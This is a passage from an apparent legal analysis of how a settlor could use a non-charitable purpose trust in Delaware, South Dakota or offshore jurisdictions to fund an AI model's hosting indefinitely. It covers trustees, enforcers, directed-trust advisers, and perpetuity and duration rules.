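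The Isle of Man requires at least two trustees, one of them a regulated professional on the island. The British Virgin Islands also requires a locally regulated "designated person" among the trustees. Jersey requires only one trustee and places no special condition on who it is. If the last trustee is gone and the trust document provides no way to replace it, that trustee's personal representative or liquidator can appoint the next one. This is useful for a trust that may outlive several trust companies.

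The purpose-trust sections in Delaware and South Dakota do not require a particular kind of trustee, but a settlor who lives elsewhere should hire a trust company in the state whose law she chooses. *Delaware's New Family Trust Company Act* (2026), published by a law firm, warns that too little contact with the chosen state could have "undesirable consequences".

Both states' laws pose risks for a careless drafter. In South Dakota, the risk is the trustee's broad discretion. Unless the trust document provides otherwise, South Dakota Legislature's *An Act to revise certain provisions regarding trusts*, passed in 2018, gives the trustee "full discretion" to interpret the purposes consistently with the terms and to decide how to spend the money. This is useful in a trust that will need to replace hardware repeatedly. It also lets the trustee help decide what "my model" means, though the hash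 in the sample clause leaves little room for dispute.

The same Act does not require filings, reports, periodic accounts or even separate funds unless a court or the trust document does. This keeps a small trust cheap to run, but the trust company could leave the computer off for years without breaking a reporting rule. Anyone who chooses South Dakota should therefore have the document require the quarterly tests in the sample clause, yearly accounts, and a bank account used only for this trust's money.

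Vacancies can be hard to fill in a Delaware purpose trust. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes a default rule, in force since July 2026, that lets beneficiaries fill an empty office by unanimous agreement if the trust document provides no workable way to fill it. A pure purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so this rule does not help the woman. Her document should say how to choose every successor, or her trust may need a court or a formal agreement each time someone resigns.

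### Paying a hosting company

Suppose the trustee pays a hosting company $40,000 a year to house the machine and keep the model running, and this is nearly everything the trust spends. The company might argue that it is the trust's beneficiary, since there is no other candidate.

Morris Nichols points out that a beneficiary may have the right to demand an accounting and the standing to interfere with the trust's purpose. If the model's host were a beneficiary, it could use the accounts to see how much money was left before quoting next year's price. It could also ask a court to stop the trustee from moving the model to a cheaper host.

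The 2025 Delaware rule that keeps a paid repair engineer from becoming a beneficiary also rules out most of the argument that the hosting company is one. The company is then an ordinary supplier, which can sue on its contract if the trustee doesn't pay but has no say in how the trustee runs the trust. The rule applies to trusts regardless of when they were created.

The rule protects the trust only from someone whose claim rests "solely" on being paid, and a trust document can override it. A document that directs money to be spent "for the benefit of" a named host leaves the trust open to the argument that the rule was meant to prevent. So does one that gives the host's owner, perhaps a friend of the woman, some further right in the fund.

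South Dakota's purpose-trust sections contain no equivalent of Delaware's rule. For a separate chapter on court supervision of trusts, the 2018 Act even defines "beneficiary" to include a creditor with a direct financial interest who has already asserted a specific claim against the trust. A host with a disputed invoice might use this definition to take part in supervision proceedings, but that would not give it a share of the fund. The settlor can reduce the wider risk by copying Delaware's rule into her trust document.

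Under Cayman law, a beneficiary of a STAR trust is anyone who may gain an advantage from it, even indirectly. That could well include a company with a profitable hosting contract. But being a beneficiary would not in itself give the company standing to enforce the trust. It would also have no enforceable right to trust property, and so would gain none of the rights that would cause trouble.

### The statutes compared

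The table compares the main rules before any special drafting by the settlor.

| Law | Purpose allowed | Trustee | Point to watch for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Declared and "not impossible of attainment" | No special kind | Paying a host does not by itself make it a beneficiary |
| South Dakota | Any lawful non-charitable purpose, including preserving property | No special kind; wide discretion | Trust may own the model; no routine accounts unless the document requires them |
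| Cayman Islands (STAR) | Lawful and consistent with public policy | Must include a trust corporation | A named person may resolve uncertainties; no local land |
| Bermuda | Certain enough to carry out, lawful, consistent with public policy | Trust must be in writing | The purpose need not be "reasonable" |
| Jersey | "Any purpose whatsoever", unless unlawful, immoral or contrary to public policy | At least one | Holding property is expressly a purpose; no direct trust of local land |
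| Guernsey | As certain as for any other trust | Trust must be in writing | Local land allowed |
| Isle of Man | Certain, reasonable and possible; not unlawful, immoral or contrary to public policy | At least two, one a local professional | A judge may ask whether the purpose is reasonable |
| British Virgin Islands | Specific, reasonable and possible; not unlawful, immoral or contrary to public policy | At least one "designated person" | A judge may ask whether the purpose is reasonable |
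| Scotland | Specific, and neither charitable nor public | No special kind | May need an identifiable benefit |

The Isle of Man looks like the weakest choice for a perpetual trust because, according to Trident Trust, its purpose trusts end after 80 years.

### Trusts for a purpose and for people

The woman may want to provide for her friends as well as the model. South Dakota has detailed rules for such a hybrid purpose trust. If the people and the purpose are to benefit at the same time, the trustee must keep at least two separate shares and may be liable to the beneficiaries for any loss caused by failing to do so. The trustee must also consider the best interests of both the beneficiaries and the purpose.

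Suppose she puts $1.8 million in the model's share and $200,000 in a share for three friends. The friends can ask for money from their own share, but they can't object that the model's electricity bill reduces their inheritance. The trustee can't withhold money needed to maintain the model just to please the friends. The document can also include a spendthrift provision, which restricts a beneficiary's power to give away an interest and a creditor's power to seize it.

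The rule about shares suits money better than access to the model, because a trustee can't put the right to talk to the model in a separate account. If the woman only wants her friends to be able to talk to it, she should leave that as part of the purpose, as paragraph 4 of the sample clause does, and not make them beneficiaries.

She might instead want the money to go first to the model and later to the nephew. Their interests would then not be concurrent, so the rule about separate shares should not apply. But this would give the nephew the same bad incentive as the person who stood to inherit any money not spent on the black mare.

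Other jurisdictions leave more to the trust document. A STAR trust can have persons, purposes or both as its objects, and if the settlor does not divide the property between them, the trustee may do so. Jersey also allows trusts that combine the two. Beneficiaries who are all adults and all agree can often end a trust and take the property, but an amended article of Jersey's law, quoted by Mondaq, denies them that power if the terms also provide for property to go to a purpose.

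Scotland's Act likewise allows a private purpose trust to include beneficiaries. Delaware has no separate scheme for hybrids. A purpose trust there is valid without a beneficiary, and section 3556 does not forbid one. But some procedures Delaware added in 2025 apply only where there is no identifiable beneficiary, so naming even one friend as a beneficiary changes who must agree to later amendments.

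### Letting an engineer direct the bank

A bank can invest $2 million competently, but few trust officers could tell whether a move to new chips had damaged a language model. In a directed trust, the bank owns the property, pays the bills and keeps the records, while the trust document gives someone else the power to tell the bank what to do on particular matters. In the woman's case, an engineer or a small committee of engineers would hold that power.

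South Dakota's 2018 Act calls the trustee an "excluded fiduciary" for any decision that the trust document gives to somebody else. An investment trust advisor can control investments, and a distribution trust advisor can control what the trust pays out. Buying a new computer might count as either an investment or a distribution, so the document should spell out the engineer's powers instead of relying on a title. A trust protector has whatever powers the document gives it.

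Suppose the engineer directs the bank to spend $60,000 on a machine that turns out to be useless. The bank is not liable for the loss, even if the engineer breached a duty in giving the direction. The bank is also not liable for the delay if it proposes a repair that needs the engineer's approval, asks in good time and gets no answer. Anyone who sues the bank over such a loss must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in a civil claim.

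A bank would probably like this arrangement, and it may be the only basis on which a cautious bank would accept an AI model. The woman has more reason to be careful, because the bank has no duty to warn a beneficiary or third party that it would have acted differently. If the engineer told the bank to replace her model with a cheaper one, the bank could do so without saying that it disagreed.

She can change that in the document, because South Dakota lets a settlor vary most of its general trust rules. A sensible compromise is to give the bank only checks that need no technical judgment. It can compare the file's hash with the one in the will each year, and it can refuse to pay for a model with different weights until it has a certificate showing that this version passed the tests in Schedule B. Under South Dakota law, an engineer who serves as distribution trust advisor cannot also be the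 same trust's enforcer.

In Delaware, an adviser who directs a trustee is a fiduciary unless the trust document says otherwise. A committee of advisers should have three members rather than two. Under the 2026 amendments, two co-advisers must agree unanimously, so two engineers who disagreed about porting the model could leave it on a failing machine. Three co-advisers can act by majority unless the document changes that rule.

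Settlors can make similar arrangements under offshore or Scots law. In Jersey, the settlor can give someone power to direct how the trustee manages the property, and the trustee does not commit a breach of trust by obeying. Guernsey law presumes that a person who holds such a power owes no fiduciary duty, though Carey Olsen (2026) reports a proposal to reverse the presumption. Scotland's Act allows a protector, a fiduciary whose consent the trustees may need before they act.

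### What nobody has tested

Delaware's statute has at least supported substantial trusts. Organically Grown Company, a produce distributor in Oregon, wanted to protect its environmental mission after its founders retired. Gary's *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* describes how the company's lawyers rejected Oregon's version of section 409 and chose Delaware law, which lacked the restrictions that troubled them. The trust dates from April 2018, and its trustee is the Northern Trust Company of Delaware.

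Gary calls the Delaware statute "stripped-down". It supplied the basic authority, and the lawyers wrote the rest of the structure into the trust agreement. A software settlor would have to do the same. The example also shows that a large corporate trustee will take on a purpose trust with no time limit, at least when the trust owns a profitable business. A trust that owns a computer that uses electricity and earns nothing is less attractive to such a trustee.

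No well-known decision in any of these jurisdictions applies its purpose-trust statute to software. Cases are sparse even on ordinary matters. Chambers' *STAR Trusts* reports that the first published judgment on an enforcer's request for the Cayman court to approve a momentous decision came in April 2024, some 27 years after the STAR law. A settlor therefore relies on the wording of the statutes. In South Dakota and Delaware, that wording looks favorable for a file of weights. Judges there have no obvious reason to treat a purpose as invalid merely because it involves a computer, but someone will have to pay to litigate the first case.

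Other American states allow very long trusts. Alaska and New Hampshire let some trusts continue indefinitely, while the limit is about 1,000 years in Wyoming, 365 in Nevada and 360 in Tennessee. These rules are for family trusts, and a state may give purpose trusts less time, so a settlor should check its purpose-trust statute before choosing it. Oregon passed a purpose-trust statute in 2019, but designed it for trusts that hold businesses.

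### Two settlors

For a settlor with $200,000 and a model whose weights anyone may download, the main problem is fixed cost. If a trust company charges at least $5,000 a year, its fee takes at least 2.5% of the fund, and electricity is extra. Offshore lawyers and a licensed Cayman trustee would probably cost more and provide little that he needs.

He should choose South Dakota. Its statute spells out more of what he needs than Delaware's does, so his lawyer has less to draft from scratch. South Dakota requires no routine filings, which saves money, and the few reports he does need can be a page long. If every trustee he names refuses the job or goes out of business, a court must name another.

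He can also use a simpler trust because his model is public. If the trustee loses every copy, a successor can download the model from a stranger and verify it with the hash. He needs real security only for his own prompts and memory files, which are small and easy to copy.

Delaware better suits a woman with $50 million and a private model, mainly because of its rule on suppliers. She will need long contracts with hosts and several engineers on call. Her trustee may hold the only copies of the model, so a mistake could be irreversible and a theft could be very profitable. She can also use Delaware's large trust industry and a court with long experience of complex trusts, though Morris Nichols, which praises both, makes its money from them.

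The Cayman Islands is a serious alternative for her. The compulsory records are valuable when so much money is at stake, and she could easily afford them. The power to name someone who resolves uncertainties is better than anything in section 3556. But an American settlor can write much of this into a Delaware document and avoid having a foreign court supervise an American trust company. The Cayman Islands could be the better choice for someone who already lives and keeps her servers abroad.

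At her level of wealth, she might want her own trustee. Delaware's Family Trust Company Act, signed in July 2026, creates a kind of private trust company that is cheaper and needs less capital. The state will not normally require more than $375,000 in capital and surplus, and Morris Nichols expects the application fees to stay under about $35,000. Together these come to less than 1% of her fund but more than twice the other settlor's entire fund. She would also pay $5,000 to $25,000 a year for the licence, the cost of an annual examination, and premiums for at least $5 million of liability cover per occurrence.

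It is unclear whether such a company could serve her purpose trust. The company may act only for "family members", a term that covers relatives to the tenth degree and trusts for their benefit. The official summary of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 5 and Title 12* refers more loosely to a family's "related trusts", which might include a purpose trust she funds. The state's banking commissioner can also count an individual with a close, family-like relationship to the family as a member, but that power doesn't seem meant for software.

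Until the commissioner or a court answers the question, she should hire a commercial Delaware trust company and have a committee of three engineers direct it. The trust document should let the committee move the trust to a family company later, and it should name the people who will choose the engineers' successors.

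## How long the trust may last

A settlor who names people to choose the engineers' successors expects the trust to outlive the engineers. Four common-law rules could prevent that. The rule against perpetuities limits how long a gift can stay undecided, and the duration rule for purpose trusts limits how long such a trust can run. The rule against accumulations limits how long a trustee can save income. The rule against restraints on alienation stops a settlor from making property impossible to sell. Lawyers sometimes use "perpetuities" for more than one of these rules, which can mislead a settlor because a state that has abolished one may have kept another.

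### Vesting and ending

The rule against perpetuities applies to future interests, which are rights to receive property later. An interest vests once it belongs to a known person who only has to wait for it. The rule voids a future interest unless it is certain to vest or fail within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. Simmons connects this period with the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* (1682) and the idea that donors should be able to provide for the relatives they know, and for the next generation until it grows up.

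Courts read the word "certain" strictly. Dukeminier and Krier's *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* gives the example of a trust that pays income to a seventy-year-old, then to that person's children for life, and finally gives the capital to the grandchildren then living. The gift to the grandchildren is void because the law presumes that a seventy-year-old may have another child, who might live for more than 21 years after everyone now alive has died. Pennsylvania softened the rule in 1947 by letting judges wait and see what actually happened. Under a later uniform act, they can wait ninety years.

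The woman can easily satisfy this rule. In *Renner's Estate*, a Pennsylvania case, a testator left money to maintain her pets and gave whatever remained to Mary Riesing. Riesing's interest vested at once, although she might have to wait decades for the money. If the woman leaves any surplus to her nephew by name, his interest also vests at her death. A gift of the surplus to "those of my nephew's descendants who are alive when the model can no longer run" is void under the common-law rule, because the date could be centuries away.

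The duration rule is a much bigger problem. Hirsch writes in *Trusts for Purposes*, as quoted by Simmons, that courts "unanimously" require trusts for definite non-charitable purposes to terminate, rather than vest, within the perpetuities period. *Renner's Estate* suggests why a second rule might be needed. If vesting were the only test, a settlor could make any purpose trust perpetual by giving a named person the surplus on the first day.

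The woman's instruction to keep her model able to run breaks the duration rule because it has no end date. She can't use the model's life to measure the trust's duration, since only human lives count. In 1964, a California court struck down a trust paying $50 a week for two dogs for this reason. Simmons says that even a trust for a mayfly would fail where the traditional rule applies.

A savings clause can let a trust run for nearly as long as the law allows by ending it just before the legal limit. George Bernard Shaw's will set a period ending 20 years after the death of the last descendant of King George V who was alive when Shaw died. Simmons estimates that a trust with such a clause may last about ninety years, which is a long time to run one language model but not forever. A savings clause also can't extend the flat 21-year limit in the Uniform Trust Code.

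### Saving money and forbidding sale

The rule against accumulations became famous through the will of Peter Thellusson, a rich Englishman who died in 1797. He left more than £600,000 to grow during the lives of his sons and living grandchildren, after which his three oldest surviving descendants would share it. One projection put the final sum at £140 million. The House of Lords upheld the will because the accumulation would stop within the perpetuities period, but Parliament was alarmed and set tighter limits for later settlors. Litigation and the trustees' mistakes left only a modest sum when the trust ended after nearly 59 years.

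England repealed its limits on accumulating income in 2009, but some American states still restrict accumulation to the perpetuities period. A server fund could easily break that limit. Suppose the woman's $2 million earns $100,000 a year, and the trustee spends $60,000 and saves the rest for the next machine. A direction to do this forever would accumulate income for longer than those states allow, even though the saving is sensible management.

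Simmons also raises the possibility that money spent on a purpose does not count as a "distribution", so the law might still treat a trustee who spends all $100,000 on the model as accumulating it. This seems a poor reading, since money already spent on electricity has not accumulated, but the expense of a lawsuit to settle the question is worth avoiding.

A settlor who wants the fund to grow for centuries before anyone runs the model faces a further objection. In 1964 a Pennsylvania court rejected a charitable trust's 400-year accumulation as "absurd" and "charitably purposeless", even though charities usually get more latitude than private trusts.

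Whether the trust restrains alienation depends on its wording. In 1947, a Connecticut court struck down a plan to maintain a woman's house in perpetuity as a place to keep her ashes and her daughter's. In 2016, Wyoming's highest court upheld a direction to keep a ranch, but that trust was partly charitable and allowed the trustee to sell if economic conditions required it.

Paragraph 7 of the sample clause also gives the woman's trustee a way out, because keeping the model is a request, not a duty. Saying so expressly matters in South Dakota, where the law presumes that a settlor means to impose a duty.

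### A dog at 75 cents a day

George Searight of Wayne County, Ohio, died in 1948, and his will raised the question of whether a trust can satisfy the duration rule by running out of money. He left his dog Trixie to Florence Hand and set aside $1,000, from which his executor was to pay her 75 cents a day for as long as the dog lived. Any money left when Trixie died would go to whichever of five named people were then alive. The state's tax department sought inheritance tax on the money and argued, among other things, that the gift was void.

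In *In re Searight's Estate* (1950), the Court of Appeals of Ohio upheld a $1,000 bequest for a dog's care, to be paid out at 75 cents a day. The judge worried that people could set up trusts measured by the lives of long-lived animals such as crocodiles, elephants and sea turtles, but thought that Searight had limited this one by fixing the daily rate. Without interest, the money would last three years and 238⅓ days. At 6% interest, which the judge considered high, it would last four years and 57½ days. Both periods were well under 21 years.

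Simmons calls this reasoning "neat but wrong". Under the common law rule, a trust must be certain to end within the permitted period, and the court had shown only that this one almost certainly would, because its calculation relied on a predicted interest rate. Trixie's keep cost about $274 a year, so a bank paying a little over 27% would have kept the fund going for as long as the dog lived. No Ohio bank would realistically have offered that rate, but the rule counts even remote possibilities, such as a seventy-year-old having a child.

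Simmons's objection is sound under the duration rule. Simmons also suggests that the gift of the surplus might vest too late, but this looks mistaken because each of the five had to be alive to take a share. Each share would therefore vest or fail within the lifetime of someone alive when Searight died. The gift in *Searight* thus satisfies the rule on vesting but, on a strict view, breaks the duration rule.

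### A server at $20 a day

Suppose somebody leaves $100,000 to run a server at $20 a day. Without interest, the money lasts 5,000 days, or 13.7 years. A judge who followed *Searight* and ignored interest would uphold the trust.

Interest makes the money last longer. A 6% return brings in nearly $6,000 in the first year, which covers most of the server's $7,300 yearly cost, so the capital shrinks slowly. If *F* is the fund, *c* the yearly cost and *r* the return, compounded continuously, the money lasts ln(*c* / (*c* − *rF*)) / *r* years. If *rF* is at least *c*, the fund never runs out.

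| Annual return | How long $100,000 lasts at $20 a day |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.7 years |
| 3% | 17.6 years |
| 4.4% | 21.0 years |
| 6% | 28.8 years |
| 7% | 45.6 years |
| 7.3% or more | Forever |

The 6% figure ranges from about 27 to 30 years, depending on how interest is credited and bills are paid. The Ohio court credited interest twice a year on the average balance, which gives about 28 years.

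The server trust is valid under *Searight* if the judge assumes a return of 4% and invalid if the judge assumes 5%. An ordinary return can make a server fund last 21 years, whereas Trixie's fund would have needed an unrealistically high one. On the strict common-law test, the server trust fails whatever return the judge assumes, because the return could exceed 4.4% and the fund would then last more than 21 years.

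The will in Searight also fixed the amount to be paid. If a will tells the trustee to pay whatever the server costs, no calculation can show when the money will run out, because electricity or hardware might become cheaper. For anyone who has to rely on the old law, writing an end date into the will is safer than depending on a judge to assume a low interest rate.

### What South Dakota and Delaware repealed

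Dukeminier and Krier identify the federal generation-skipping transfer tax, which Congress reintroduced in 1986, as the main reason states abolished the rule against perpetuities. The tax gave each donor an exemption and set no limit on how long an exempt trust could last, so a family could avoid transfer tax for as many generations as state law let the trust run. Most of the states that abolished the rule were not considering trusts for animals or software.

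Northern Trust's *Advantages of Delaware Trusts* (2026) compares $15 million that grows at 5% for 75 years in an exempt trust with the same sum passed down outright and taxed at 40% every 25 years. The trust grows to about $582 million, while the family without one has about $126 million. Northern Trust sells these trusts, and its example assumes that nobody spends anything, but the potential tax savings help explain why states competed for the business. At least seventeen jurisdictions had abolished the rule for perpetual or near-perpetual trusts by 2003, and Jotwell reports that most states have now either abolished or weakened it.

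A legislature focused on family wealth may overlook purpose trusts and repeal only the rule against perpetuities, in which case the duration rule may survive. A settlor should therefore look for a statute that names both rules.

The last sentence of South Dakota's section 55-1-20, as it appears on the South Dakota Legislature's site, removes the common-law rule against perpetuities, any rule restricting the accumulation of income, and any common-law rule limiting how long a non-charitable purpose trust may last. That sentence does not mention restraints on alienation, and Dukeminier and Krier refer to a separate South Dakota rule against suspending the power of alienation. A trust usually satisfies such a rule by letting the trustee sell, so the woman's will should expressly give her trustee that power, even though she hopes the trustee will never use it.

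Delaware's purpose-trust statute, section 3556, sets no time limit, but that omission alone would not repeal a common-law limit. The repeal is in a different title of the Delaware Code, in section 503(a) of *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations*. Under that section, no interest in personal property held in trust is void because of the rule against perpetuities, any common-law rule limiting the duration of purpose trusts, "or otherwise". Personal property means almost anything except land, so it includes money, computers, drives and copyrights. Section 506 validates every direction to accumulate income.

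The words "or otherwise" might also protect a ban on selling the model. Relying on them would be unwise, because a judge could strike out the ban and leave every interest in the trust intact. In either state, an absolute ban gives the settlor little benefit and creates an avoidable risk.

### A data centre in Delaware

Delaware still has a time limit for land. If the woman with $50 million wants her trust to own the building where her model runs, section 503(b) lets the trust hold it for 110 years, counted from the later of the day the trust acquires the building and the day the trust becomes irrevocable. The trustee must then distribute the building as if the trust had ended, but the trust keeps everything else it owns.

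If the document does not say who gets the building, the building goes to the people entitled to the trust's income. A pure purpose trust has no such people, so the building goes instead to the relatives who would have inherited it if the woman had died on that day without a will. A distant descendant of her nephew could therefore come to own the building that houses the model.

She can avoid this by having a company own the building and the trust own the company. Section 503(e) of the Delaware Code treats an interest in a company as personal property even if the company owns only land. Northern Trust describes the same method. Using a company also avoids a dispute over whether generators and cooling equipment bolted to the building have legally become part of the land.

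Someone will have to keep the company in existence. If it ceases to exist and the trust owns the land directly, the trustee may either give the land away under the 110-year rule or transfer it to a new company. The trust document should require the transfer to a new company, because the woman would not want the trustee to have that choice.

The land limit is unlikely to affect a sensible trustee. Each new parcel has its own 110-year period, and few data centres will be worth keeping for that long. A trustee who moves the model every few decades would never reach the limit. The limit matters more for a settlor who wants to preserve a particular building along with the machine, perhaps as a museum.

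### Offshore periods

Most of the offshore jurisdictions that compete for this business set no limit on how long a purpose trust may last. Cayman STAR trusts and British Virgin Islands purpose trusts can be perpetual. Trusts in Jersey and Guernsey may continue indefinitely unless their terms provide otherwise. Bermuda abolished its perpetuities rule for new trusts in 2009, except for land in Bermuda. The exception is the Isle of Man, which limits purpose trusts to 80 years.

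### Constitutions that forbid perpetuities

Some American legislatures may have had no power to allow perpetual trusts. Horowitz and Sitkoff (2014), in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, found that nine states have constitutions that prohibit "perpetuities": Arizona, Arkansas, Montana, Nevada, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Texas and Wyoming. Five of those states had passed statutes purporting to allow perpetual trusts. Delaware and South Dakota are not among the nine.

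Horowitz and Sitkoff base their argument on the historical meaning of "perpetuity". For centuries, English landowners tried to create unbreakable entails so that land would pass down the family line and no heir could sell it. Horowitz and Sitkoff conclude that the constitutional bans were aimed at such entails "in form or in function", and that a perpetual trust functions as one.

*State Constitution Perpetuities Provisions* (Raatz, 2017) accepts much of this history but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the drafters objected to property that nobody could sell, so their objection does not cover a trust whose trustee can sell its assets. North Carolina's Supreme Court used this reasoning in 1820, when it held that a perpetual charitable trust was not a perpetuity because the trustee could sell the property. In 2010 the state's Court of Appeals upheld the repeal of the common-law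 rule against perpetuities. John Chipman Gray dismissed several of these constitutional clauses as "simply pieces of declamation".

The reply is weaker in Arizona, whose constitution forbids perpetuities and entailments. In 2018 the Arizona Attorney General advised a state senator that two statutory provisions were likely unconstitutional. One allowed future interests to vest up to 500 years after their creation, and the other allowed perpetual trusts. The opinion does not bind a court, but it would be a useful starting point for a relative who wanted to challenge a trust.

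Texas has allowed trusts to last 300 years since 2021. Estateably, a company that sells estate software, questions whether that change is constitutional. Arkansas began allowing trusts to last 365 years in 2023, although its constitution says that perpetuities "shall not be allowed".

A software trust keeps no fortune in a family, so it resembles an entail less than a trust for someone's descendants does. If the bans are aimed at restrictions on sale, as Raatz argues, the sample clause should survive because the trustee may sell the model. A will that forbade any sale would be more likely to violate the bans, on Raatz's reading, than an ordinary family trust.

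The woman should worry most that choosing another state's law may not protect the trust. Suppose she lives in Texas and chooses South Dakota law, and her nephew sues in Texas. Horowitz and Sitkoff conclude that a court in a state with a constitutional ban may not recognise a perpetual trust, even if another state's law permits it. Raatz expressly does not address that point. The woman can reduce the risk by creating the trust during her lifetime and keeping its trustee and money in South Dakota, which would make it harder for a Texas court to control either.

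### Repealed limits can come back

South Dakota and Delaware removed their time limits by ordinary statute, so their legislatures can restore them the same way. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, proposes a model statute for perpetual trusts, drawing on the history of the entail. Crawford wants time limits for purpose trusts in particular, and caps on the resources settlors can commit to them.

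Neither proposal threatens the woman's trust today, and both states earn money from perpetual trusts. But political opinion can change greatly in a century, and Thellusson's will shows how quickly one conspicuous fortune can provoke a legislature to act. A trust holding $50 million for an AI model with no living users might do the same.

A new limit might apply only to trusts created after it. Thellusson's trust continued after Parliament changed the law, and if a legislature cuts short an existing family trust, the beneficiaries are likely to complain that it has taken their property. A purpose trust has less protection because it has no beneficiaries to complain, and the people who would receive the money if the trust ended early would probably support the change.

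The trust document can let the trustee move the trust to another jurisdiction if a legislature proposes a limit on how long it may last. The trustee should be able to do this while the bill is pending, since the new law might also restrict the power to leave.

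## Who enforces the trust

A trustee that can move the trust abroad to escape a hostile legislature could also move it to escape a strict court. So somebody outside the trust company must be able to object to such a move, and in a purpose trust that person is the enforcer.

Suppose again that the company unplugs the woman's computer in year five. Her enforcer asks for the accounts, notices that the electricity bill has fallen to almost nothing, and writes to the company. If the company does nothing, the enforcer can ask a court to make it restart the model, repay the fees it took while the machine was off, or hand over to another trustee. In most years, the enforcer should only need to read reports and agree or object when the company wants to do something the document doesn't clearly cover.

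Simmons compares the enforcer to a private attorney general, because the attorney general is the official who oversees charities. No state has its attorney general enforce non-charitable purpose trusts, and Simmons thinks that would be poor policy because these trusts may not benefit the public. The settlor therefore has to find an enforcer and a successor.

### The office in South Dakota

South Dakota requires purpose trusts to have an enforcer. Under section 55-1-21.4 of the state's code, *Enforcement of purpose of trust by enforcer*, an enforcer named in the trust document must enforce the purpose. If nobody is acting, the court must appoint one or more enforcers and their successors, but someone has to tell the court about the vacancy first. The trust cannot fail for lack of an enforcer.

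The enforcer may demand reasonable information from the trustee, including periodic accounts. This right is important in a state that requires no routine accounts. The enforcer may also petition the court, and may consent or object to anything that concerns the trust's purpose or administration.

An enforcer there is a fiduciary who must enforce the purpose as the document states it. Even an enforcer who feels sure that the woman would have loved the developer's latest model must insist on the old one. The enforcer receives reasonable pay unless the document provides otherwise. An enforcer may also serve as trust protector, but not as trustee. If there are several enforcers, a majority can act.

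The South Dakota Legislature's *Removal of enforcer*, the next section of the code, lets the trustee ask a court to remove an enforcer. The court may do so if the enforcer has seriously breached the duty or is unfit or unwilling to serve. It may also remove an enforcer over significant and unjustified hostility or lack of cooperation between the enforcer and the trustee or its advisors, or if a substantial change of circumstances means that removal would best serve the trust's purpose.

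An annoyed trust company could try to exploit this. An enforcer who has sent six letters about a missing test may well seem hostile to the people receiving them, though a judge ought to find them justified if the test really is missing. A worse gap is that the section mentions only the trustee as a petitioner, and the trustee has little reason to complain about an enforcer who never writes. The trust document can add other procedures, so the woman should let any co-enforcer, and any friend with a right to talk to the model, ask for an enforcer's removal.

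### The office in Delaware

Delaware's statute is more permissive. A purpose trust there "may be enforced" by a person appointed in the trust document. If the document appoints no one, or the last appointee can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone.

The Delaware General Assembly added much of the detail in 2025. An enforcer is now a fiduciary unless the trust document provides otherwise. A friend who agrees to serve unpaid may ask for that exception. The woman would do better to pay the friend than to grant it, because an enforcer without the duty is free to ignore the job. Anyone who accepts appointment also submits to Delaware's courts in matters related to the trust. That helps if the only person who understands her model lives in Berlin, although collecting damages from that person in Germany would be a separate problem.

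The document may give an enforcer, or anybody else, exclusive standing to enforce the trust. This prevents suits by cranks and disappointed relatives, but if the only person with standing loses interest, nobody else can enforce the trust. Nobody can modify a trust without beneficiaries under the state's out-of-court procedure unless each serving enforcer consents, or at least does not object, in writing. The document can change that default, but the woman has no obvious reason to do so.

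Unlike South Dakota, Delaware does not expressly stop a trustee from acting as enforcer of the same trust. Her document should.

A Delaware enforcer can also resign on 30 days' written notice if the trust document provides a way to choose a successor but has no rule on resigning. The July 2026 amendments, which Morris Nichols summarises, extend the state's rules on vacancies to enforcers and to the people with power to appoint them. If the trust document requires an enforcer, those people have 60 days to fill a vacancy after learning of it, after which the law treats them as having declined.

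The beneficiaries' default power to fill the office does not help the woman's trust, so she should copy the 60-day limit into her trust document and have the choice pass to a second named person.

### Cayman, Jersey and Bermuda

Under section 100 of the Cayman Trusts Act, only the enforcers have standing to enforce a STAR trust (Walkers, *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts*, 2024). The enforcers also have the right to information, according to Chambers. If the woman made her friends beneficiaries of a STAR trust, they could not sue even over their own share unless she also made them enforcers.

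The Cayman court has begun to treat these enforcers much as it treats trustees. In *AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited* (2024), an enforcer wanted to tell the trustee how to use the rights attached to some company shares. Appleby's *A New 'Star' is Born* calls this step pivotal to the trust's purpose. JD Supra reports that Mr Justice Kawaley approved the decision in advance, applying the same principles as when a trustee asks for approval. An enforcer facing an irreversible choice, such as whether to let the trustee abandon the original weights, could ask for the same protection. *STAR enforcer* (Peedom, 2025) describes another enforcer who sought costs orders against beneficiaries whose conduct had run up large bills for the trust. Both enforcers were active, but their trusts could evidently afford litigation.

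Jersey, like South Dakota, requires an enforcer who is not a trustee. The terms of the trust must provide for one, and for a replacement whenever there is none. Bermuda dropped its requirement for an enforcer in 1998 and now lets several kinds of people apply to the court, including the settlor and anyone else who the judge thinks has a sufficient interest.

### If the trustee and the enforcer both do nothing

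Simmons imagines a trust for the care of a poodle. The trustee neglects the dog, which dies, and the enforcer does nothing about it. The poodle has no claim against the enforcer and leaves no estate that could bring one. By contrast, an idle attorney general may lose an election, and a careless guardian may have to compensate the child. Simmons argues that if an idle enforcer faces no consequence, neither does an idle trustee, and perhaps there was never a real obligation.

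Making the enforcer a fiduciary only partly solves the problem, because somebody still has to enforce that duty. If someone appoints a later enforcer, that enforcer might sue the earlier one and recover money for the trust. The statutes differ most in who can go to court while the first enforcer is still in office but doing nothing.

| Law | Who else can go to court about an idle enforcer or a neglected trust |
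|---|---|
| South Dakota | The trustee, and anyone the trust document adds |
| Delaware | Anyone whose interest in the purpose goes beyond a general public interest, unless the document excludes them |
| Cayman Islands | The trustee, another enforcer, or anyone the document authorises |
| Jersey | The trustee, the Attorney General, or anyone else with the court's permission |
| Bermuda | The settlor (unless excluded), the trustee, or anyone with a sufficient interest; the Attorney General if nobody else will act |

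Jersey and Bermuda have the best backstop on paper, because the Attorney General could take up a case however the settlor drafted the trust. It seems unlikely, though, that one would do so for a chatbot that has been shut down.

Delaware's rule is useful while the woman's friends are alive. A friend with a right to talk to the model very probably has more than a general public interest in it, and so could ask the court to replace the enforcer, though a stranger who likes old software probably could not. In South Dakota, someone might argue that an enforcer who does nothing is not "acting", so the court must appoint another. That seems a fair reading, but the section gives outsiders no express right to argue it.

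So the problem Simmons raises remains. Once the friends have died, a Delaware or South Dakota trust can be neglected for decades if the trustee and the enforcer both lose interest. It would still be valid under the statute, but its money would be wasted.

### Two purpose trusts in technology

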